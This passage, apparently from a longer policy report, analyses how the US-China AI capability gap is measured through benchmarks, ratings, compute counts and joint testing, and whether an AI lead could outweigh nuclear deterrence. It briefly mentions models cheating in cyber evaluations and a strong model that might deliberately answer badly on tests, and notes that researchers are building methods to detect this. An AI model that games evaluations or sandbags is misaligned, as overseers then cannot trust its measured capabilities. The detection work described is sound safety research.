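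Speed could also help the leader. American factories took four years to go from two bombs to 170, because plutonium and enriched uranium were so hard to make. A company can copy a new AI model to every suitable data centre it controls within days, so a small lead might become a large military advantage before diplomats had agreed on an agenda. But Stafford and Trager point out that a country that has almost built an atomic bomb has gained very little, while partial progress in AI is useful at every stage. A follower in AI would therefore lose more by stopping early than the Soviet Union would have lost in 1946.

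Finally, the American government owned the bomb. The Manhattan Project was a military programme, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission control of everything it had built, so Truman could offer to hand all of it to an international authority. By contrast, private companies build the leading American AI systems, and a president who promised to limit or share them would need the legal power to overrule their owners. Governments have some such powers, including export controls and, in an extreme case, nationalisation. But a Chinese negotiator would have to judge whether an American president could make the companies comply, and whether the next president would want to.

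## What tests of AI systems reveal about who is ahead

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an AI model that anyone can download and run. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On the US government's tests, it was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both comparisons come from the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

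DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the best models, according to Chris McGuire, who quotes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The company and the US government therefore agreed that American models were ahead, but their estimates of the lead differed by two to five months. This disagreement is much smaller than the one between Washington and Moscow over when the atomic monopoly would end, but it concerns only released models and their test performance.

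### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, in cyberattacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them for their results. Two were held-out tests, whose tasks are not public, so developers should not have been able to train on them. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language.

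CAISI then combined the results using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and it estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, even though 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. CAISI reports ability in points. A 200-point advantage triples a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and a 400-point advantage multiplies them by ten.

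V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds of succeeding at any given task are about 14 times as high. The gap between their success rates in percentage points depends on how hard the task is.

| Difficulty of task | V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
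|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 43% | 38 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Easy | 95% | 99.6% | 5 points |

The gap between two AI systems can vary widely from test to test. On a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI converts the gap from points to months by finding when American models were as good as V4 Pro is now. GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed about as well as V4 Pro did in April 2026, which gives a gap of eight months. CAISI also draws a trend line through each country's best models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead.

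The method reduces each model to a single ability, which can hide large differences between fields. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model trailed GPT-5 by half a percentage point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general and scientific knowledge, but by more than 33 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

The measured gap can also depend on how much weight each field gets. CAISI counts its five fields equally, so mathematics, where V4 Pro scored at least 96% on every test, counts as much as cyber, where it took only one test and CAISI estimated its score from a sample of the tasks. A defence ministry would probably choose different weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was level overall with an American model from December, six months earlier, but level in cyber with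 one from February, four months earlier.

### Percentages, points and months

Most American estimates give the gap between American and Chinese models in months. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In September 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) gave the usual Western estimate as around six months. In November, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The same month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

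Other estimates make the two countries look almost equal. The 2026 AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 9% for May and 6% for June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a figure of around 3% from the same firm.

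The 2.7% comes from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points. Opus had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed about 1,464, so the lead was 2.7% of Dola-Seed's score. By the usual formula for chess ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Opus about 56 times in 100.

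The percentage means very little, because the zero on a rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, voters would still prefer Opus 56 times in 100, but its lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. Votes also measure something different from CAISI's tests, because two models may answer an everyday question equally well even if only one could break into a company's network.

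A gap measured in months is easier to understand than one measured in points, but it depends on how fast the leader has been improving. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were an average of four months and eight points behind closed American ones on its index. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. At the earlier rate, the same gap in points would have taken nearly twice as many months to build up.

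The gap in months can also be measured in two ways. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. The forward-looking gap was 11 months, because on the trend for Chinese models as a whole, China would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027.

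Published figures on the gap in AI capabilities nearly always describe the past, because estimating the future gap requires a forecast. A government deciding whether to sign a deal or wait needs that forecast, and two governments can easily disagree about it even if they accept every past test result.

| Source of the estimate | Date | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations | April 2026 | V4 and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
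| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, on nine tests | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Votes on the best models' answers | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by China Daily | October 2026 | Top models | around 3% |
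| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted by China Daily | October 2026 | Large AI models | 2 to 3 months |
| Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Leading laboratories | 6 to 9 months |

### Who publishes which figure

CAISI has a stake in the result because part of its job is to help secure American leadership in AI. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). A Chinese official might reasonably discount the result because of that stake, although CAISI describes its method in detail and confirmed some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own scores to check that it was running their models properly.

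But the small percentages came from an American university and an American-owned research firm, and Chinese newspapers then reported them. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) presented Stanford's result as evidence that the gap had largely closed. American officials can cite a gap of eight months and Chinese officials a gap of 3% without inventing anything, just as the Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards chose different pay comparisons.

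Chinese experts also disagree with each other in public. In the same China Daily article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and using software tools. CAISI's results for V4 Pro show a similar pattern. Experts on the two sides may therefore agree more than the headlines suggest, though public statements don't reliably show what either government believes.

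### What can change a score

A benchmark stops being informative once most good models get nearly everything right. Stanford HAI notes that tests meant to stay hard for years now reach this point within months. Testers then need harder tasks, and a gap that seemed to have closed may reappear on the new test.

How testers run a model can affect its score as much as the model itself does. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but a rival government would want to know what OpenAI could achieve if it tried, and the adapted setup gives a better idea of that.

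Much smaller changes in how a model is tested can also outweigh the difference between countries. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 its mathematics tests, it used a short prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that told the model how to lay out its answers. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. With it, GLM-5.2 was less than two percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on all three tests. A tester who left out the prompt could have reported a clear American lead in mathematics.

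Testers must also decide how much computing power a model may use on each task. The British government's AI Security Institute has shown that raising the usual limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the best ones seem to be improving. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not show the skill the test was meant to measure.

Developers may tune models to public tests, knowingly or not. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which is not public, the gap was 34 percentage points instead of seven. The wider gap may mean that DeepSeek trained for the public test, or that PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 73% and 41% on the same two tests, almost exactly like V4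 Pro, so if tuning explains the pattern, it affected the American model too.

A developer can get a flattering result without any tuning by choosing which tests to publish. Moonshot reported 35 tests for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The list included 12 tests of vision but none of cyberattacks, and scaling01 found little serious mathematics in it. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems, but at least four months behind on Epoch's index.

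Scores for single models are imprecise, even on a careful index. Epoch gives Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model from September 2025, a score of 145, with a margin of error from about 140 to 153. The bottom of that range is just below the score of an OpenAI model from January 2025, and the top is just above the score of one from December 2025. Two analysts could reasonably disagree by almost a year about how good the model was. Averaging over many models reduces this problem, which is one reason to trust Epoch's seven-month estimate more than any figure for a single release.

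### What never reaches a public test

CAISI's comparison of the United States and China covers only released models. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave it only to selected organisations. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back even better models that summer. Chinese companies may do the same.

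A backward-looking gap would not reveal that the leader had built a much better model. scaling01 points out that Mythos Preview did not change the estimate for Kimi K3, because that estimate depends on when an older American model reached K3's level. If an American laboratory secretly built a model ten times better than anything released, V4 Pro would still be eight months behind on CAISI's measure. The most widely quoted kind of figure is therefore of little use for detecting the kind of lead Aschenbrenner has in mind, in which the leader suddenly pulls away.

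The American government can also examine Chinese models much more closely than the Chinese government can examine American ones. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. It also tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, so that the models would attempt dangerous cyber tasks. A Chinese tester using the public versions might get refusals and underrate the models. Beijing would then have to take CAISI's word for the American scores, including those on private tests, which are harder to train for but which Beijing cannot inspect.

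Some test results never become public. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then languished inside the government. Companies also withhold findings. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, and they said they had restricted access to the findings. Chinese officials who read the statement would learn that American AI had found weaknesses, but not how much it could do with them.

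A secret state programme would be even harder to measure. Instead of training a new model from scratch, a Chinese military laboratory could download GLM-5.2 and train it further on classified material, and an American agency could make a similar arrangement with a company. The public version's score would then be closer to a minimum for what the state could do. Each government knows what it has added to its own models but has to guess what the other has added, and this kind of private information can produce mutual optimism.

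### More chips or better models

A state with worse models can make up some of the difference with more computing power. Suppose one model solves a task half the time and another solves it one time in five. If the tries are independent, a state that runs the weaker model seven times has a 79% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for a single try with the better model.

Running a model more times does not help with a task it cannot do at all. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that let an intruder run any code, while Kimi K3 did so with none. But K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best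 American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, so more attempts would probably produce more successes.

The United States leads in chips as well as models. Wang estimates that it has about seven times China's computing capacity. McGuire says DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most of its customers, so comparing single models understates how much more AI the United States can use at once.

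Chinese models are often cheaper to run, which narrows the gap further. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Someone could buy about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The study found that the leading open-weight models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills, and further behind on the simulated networks than on other tests. It did not compare what the models could achieve for the same money.

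Michael Horowitz, writing alongside McGuire, thinks having the best model matters less than how quickly a country puts good-enough AI to use, which no test of a model measures.

### Why a state cannot simply show its strength

The leader could try to settle who is ahead by showing its rival what it can do. The United States could demonstrate the atomic bomb without teaching anyone how to stop one, but a rival that learns about a cyberattack can repair the weakness the attack exploits.

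Suppose governments A and B could go to war over a prize worth 100, and A would win with probability 0.8 because its AI has found a way into B's military networks. B does not know this and puts A's chance at 0.5. War would cost each side 10. A wants at least 70 and B will concede at most 60, so they cannot agree. If A reveals what it has found, B will believe it but will also repair its networks, which cuts A's chance to 0.65. Both sides would then accept any deal that gives A between 55 and 75.

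Revealing its strength makes a deal possible, but A may still refuse to reveal it. If the two governments settle in the middle of that range, A gets 65, which is less than the 70 it could expect from using its secret in a war. If revealing the secret cut A's chance of winning only to 0.75, the middle of the range would be 75, and A would gain by revealing it. With an even split, A reveals a capability only if doing so lowers its chance of winning by less than its own losses from war, measured as a share of the prize. In this example, that limit is ten percentage points.

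State A might try to prove to state B that it has a capability without revealing how the capability works. For example, if A's AI had broken one of B's ciphers, B could send A an encrypted message and ask A to decrypt it. A correct answer would be very hard to fake and would not reveal the method. But B would then know to change the cipher. A would keep its advantage only until B finished the change, which might take years for a large government with old equipment.

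Inspections involve a similar difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an arms control agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that it shows a rival how to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, which they say is why states so seldom agree to limit weapons, even though building them is expensive for everyone. They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

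Iraq shows how the two needs can conflict. It could convince other governments that it had no banned weapons only by opening its most sensitive sites. But those sites also held secrets about how the regime protected itself, and the United States, which wanted to know whether Iraq was disarming, was the country most likely to bomb it.

An AI follower might have the same worry about a leader's inspectors, and a larger lead could make that worry worse. The better the leader's AI was at finding weaknesses, the more damage the leader could do with what its inspectors learned. Asymmetry could therefore reduce how much inspection the follower could safely accept, even if it also made the follower more eager for a deal.

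Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, extend this argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They look at how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, but a close look at a widely used technology exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, so technologies with both problems are the hardest to control.

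AI seems to have both. The same chips in a data centre could be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and plan cyberattacks in the afternoon. To tell the difference, an inspector might have to see the programs that were running, which would reveal commercial secrets as well as military ones. Kreps's partial openness would avoid some of this exposure, but inspectors would be unable to tell what the computers were doing.

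### What joint tests could settle

The American and Chinese governments could reduce their disagreement about who is ahead by running tests together. Each could write half the tasks and keep them secret until the day of the test. They could run both countries' models on the same kind of machine, with the same limit on computing power, and publish only the total scores. The developers could not tune their models to the tasks or choose which results to report, and neither government would have to trust the other's testers.

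The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can test a model together, although the two are allies and the model came from neither country. Government testing institutes from several countries met in Seoul in July 2026 to agree on good practice, according to UK AISI. Common rules on test setup and computing limits would help even if countries kept testing separately, because officials could then argue about results instead of methods.

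China would learn more than the United States from a joint test, since Americans can already download the leading Chinese models. That might suit a leading country that wanted its rival to see the size of its lead. But nobody could hand over a closed American model for testing, because China could keep a copy. The tests would have to run on machines that China could watch but not copy from, and both governments would have to trust that arrangement.

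Even a perfect joint test would cover only the models each side chose to enter. A weak model cannot easily fake a high score on secret tasks, but a strong one could deliberately answer badly, or its owner could enter last year's version. A follower might want to look weak to avoid tighter export controls, and a leader to avoid provoking an attack. Researchers at UK AISI have tried ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. Until such methods are reliable, a high score will be much better evidence of strength than a low score is of weakness.

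### What a count of chips could settle

Counting chips would provide narrower information than testing AI systems, but it might reveal fewer secrets. A government that knew how many advanced chips a rival had could estimate the largest model the rival could train and how many copies of a model the rival could run. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile launchers that their satellites could already count, so the agreement revealed little new. Satellites can also detect large data centres, but they cannot show which chips are inside.

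The count would have to include chips that a country is not supposed to have. McGuire reports that US officials believe DeepSeek trained V4 on banned Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and notes that the model's technical paper does not name the chips used. An honest Chinese count might therefore reveal smuggling, which would give the United States grounds for tighter controls. Beijing might not know the true number either, since smugglers have no reason to report it.

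Even with a full count of the other's chips, each side would still have to guess how well the other used them. If Wang's figures are right, the United States has had an advantage of about seven to one in computing capacity but a lead of less than a year in models. Either country could discover a more efficient training method and build a much better model without adding any chips.

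## Whether an AI lead grows, fades or turns into power

Suppose the American and Chinese governments ran joint tests and agreed that the best American models were seven months ahead. They could still disagree about whether the lead would grow or fade, and about what the United States could achieve with it against a country with nuclear weapons. Both questions require forecasts, so tests of today's models can't settle them.

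### Seven months at different speeds

When AI is improving faster, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

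At 14 points a year, seven months of progress comes to about 8 points (14 × 7/12). If progress were twice as fast, it would come to about 16 points, four-fifths of the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025).

The gap can therefore shrink in months while growing in points. If it fell from seven months to five while the pace of progress doubled, it would rise from about 8 points to about 12. A Chinese official who said that China was catching up and an American official who said that the United States was pulling away would then both be right.

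### When AI speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three ways AI could speed up its own development: by writing better AI software, designing better chips, or producing more chips. They think an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one country or company. If it also involved chip design and production, power would be spread across many countries and industries. A software explosion would also be harder for a rival to see, because it would not require new factories.

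Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics. Many models of self-improving AI use this equation, in which A is the AI's capability and k is a constant:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, so it always takes the same time to double. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and if r is above 1, each takes less time.

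Suppose a leader is twice as capable as a follower that is on the same path but seven months behind. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at later dates if the delay stayed at seven months.

| Time from now | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

In the last column, the leader's capability would become infinite after seven months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, because some limit would slow growth first. But the equation might still describe the period before then fairly well.

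In one version of the model, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much progress extra researchers add, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates towards an explosion. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8 and the leader's relative advantage slowly fades. Governments that agree about every current AI model could still disagree about β.

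Ord thinks these models neglect the generation time, the time it takes to build one AI and use it to build the next. If a generation takes seven months, a follower seven months behind is one generation behind. If the leader cuts this to one month, the same follower may be seven generations behind. Growth towards infinity requires the generation time to rapidly approach zero, but training runs and experiments take time, and Ord expects the fastest growth to end when developers can't shorten generations any further.

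He still thinks that self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The follower could catch up later if both countries' AI eventually reached the same ceiling. The lead would then be temporary, and its value would depend on what the leader could do while it lasted.

### Computing power and revenue

Computing power could also help a leader stay ahead. In the version of the model that Ord discusses, AI does all the research, and the rate of improvement is proportional to C^λ, where C is the computing power available for that research. If λ is 0.5, a country with seven times as much computing power as a rival with equally good AI would improve its AI about 2.6 times as fast.

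Dan Wang estimates that the United States has seven times as much total computing capacity as China, but other comparisons give very different numbers. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put American data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at over 24. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images and public documents that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the two companies' chips and find that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

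| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Capacity of all data centres, in gigawatts | about 2.3 to 1 |
| Dan Wang | Total computing capacity | about 7 to 1 |
| Cottier and Bye | Colossus 2 and Huawei's Horinger site | about 14 to 1 |
| Somala and Bye | Computing power of the chips Nvidia and Huawei produce | about 25 to 1 |

These figures can all be right. A gigawatt of capacity provides less computing power with Huawei's chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's. A comparison of chip production leaves out both the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already have and the chips Google designs for itself. Everlyn and colleagues also note that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Negotiators could pick whichever comparison suited them, as they could with test scores.

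A company with more chips can also serve more customers and spend the revenue on still more chips. DeepSeek lacked the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most of its customers, so it missed out on some of that revenue. But this widens the leader's relative advantage only if the leader grows at a faster rate than the follower. If one country has 700 units of computing power and another has 100, and both double every year, the difference grows from 600 to 1,200 units in a year, but the ratio stays at seven to one.

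### How a follower catches up

A follower can often copy what the leader had to discover. Aschenbrenner pointed out in Situational Awareness that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, with only a few lines of code changed. This required no theft, because Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Followers can also copy ideas from published research.

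A developer can also ask a rival's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. This transfers some of the rival's abilities without revealing how the rival produced them. It works less well if the rival restricts access to its best models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A follower that relies on imitation can close most of a gap without ever getting ahead.

A country could also lose its lead through theft. Aschenbrenner argues that a country that stole a finished AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the original owner if it took fewer precautions. In that case, a leader's progress in automating research would also make its models more valuable to steal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage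 short-lived.

The record of open-weight models suggests that new abilities spread quickly. In early 2026 they lagged closed models by an average of four months, only slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found for January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure is generous to open models, because it counts one as caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is as good. Requiring a higher score raises the gap to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, so the true gap may be even longer.

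Chinese chips are improving too. Mehran Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (*Fortune*, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026), the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX says its new chip beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures. But the H200 is not Nvidia's latest chip, and a good design does not show how many chips a company can make.

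Production is the harder problem. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought there was a very reasonable chance that China could make good enough AI chips on a large scale within a few years. Epoch AI is now much more doubtful about Huawei. It expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. AI chips need large amounts of this memory. But Epoch also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow over the same period, from nearly three times Huawei's level to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

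*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's growing electricity supply could still help it narrow the gap. But electricity is most useful to a country with enough chips to use it, so this advantage may come late.

American export policy could change the balance faster than Chinese industry can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Any forecast of the American lead therefore has to account for what the United States will sell to China. Chip exports also give the United States something valuable to offer in a negotiation, though supplying them would reduce its lead.

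### What has happened since 2023

The gap between American and Chinese models has both widened and narrowed since 2023, so leads don't consistently grow or fade. The table shows the best American score on Epoch AI's index minus the best Chinese score at the end of each month. The last column converts that gap from points into months using the average pace of improvement at the time, which was 6 points a year for the first two rows and 14 for the rest.

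| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Rough equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | Yi-34B | 9 | 18 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2 | 4 | 8 |
| January 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | 5 | 4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 7 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 9 |
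| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5 | 4 |

Whether the gap has grown or shrunk depends on the starting date. It fell from 9 points in November 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then rose to 5 by July 2026. It had widened steadily for more than a year by April 2026, but one Chinese model reversed most of that increase three months later.

Some of this movement is noise, since each July 2026 score has a margin of error of about three points either way. The figures also predate OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and exclude models that companies kept internal.

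The evidence is better that China has shared in the faster progress. The pace more than doubled in 2024, yet DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and the gap narrowed. A follower that couldn't use reasoning models would have fallen further behind. The American advantage in computing power has not steadily widened the US lead in models either. It may have kept China from taking the lead, since Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

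None of this rules out an intelligence explosion. People directed most AI research for most of this period, so the record can't show what would happen if AI did nearly all of it. An American official who expects AI to take over that work soon can accept every number in the table and still expect the lead to grow quickly, though a Chinese official can reply that people also expected earlier American leads to grow.

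Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They also expect considerable uncertainty about how large any temporary lead is and how long it will last, which would discourage the leader from trying anything dramatic. This uncertainty might make war less likely, but it would also make it harder for the leader to negotiate a deal from strength, because the follower would not know that it was going to lose.

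### What a lead could buy

Even a lasting lead in AI helps in a negotiation only if it changes what would happen without a deal. Aschenbrenner gives the example of the Gulf War, in which Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and the coalition lost 31, although Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition. He attributes the gap to guided weapons, better sensors, early stealth aircraft and other advances that were impressive but far from magical.

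He expects AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is at least ten years of progress per year. At ten years per year, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of military technology, about what the coalition had, and a seven-month lead is worth about six years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took four years, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly 15 years of progress, compared with seven months if AI didn't speed up progress at all.

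These figures count inventions, but an army needs weapons it can use. James Fearon, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would eventually build the factories and that hacking might not need any. If he is right, a lead would be most useful for cyberattacks in its first months.

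Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country win a conventional war, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But he thinks nuclear weapons changed what winning battles can achieve, because a state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, less than half of South Korea's population and thousands fewer nuclear warheads than the United States. Yet the United States can't safely invade it and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

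Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with more at stake may bid higher, even if its army is losing. If he is right, a country with an AI lead could win concessions on matters the follower cares little about, but not on the follower's survival. The follower would probably see strict limits on its AI as a threat to its survival if it thought they would leave it permanently at the leader's mercy.

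### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner's case depends on AI overcoming nuclear deterrence. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons before anyone noticed. He adds that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%.

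That example also shows how good a defence against nuclear weapons would have to be. If it stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles, three would still get through, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

A first strike has the same problem. Suppose a follower has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and the leader has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the leader has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. With a 99.9% chance for each weapon, that rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of retaliation. The leader could not test beforehand which figure was right.

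The follower could also make the attack harder. Fearon suggests disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, adding decoys and moving weapons at random, since no AI could predict random moves in advance. If AI made the oceans transparent, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could hunt them. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

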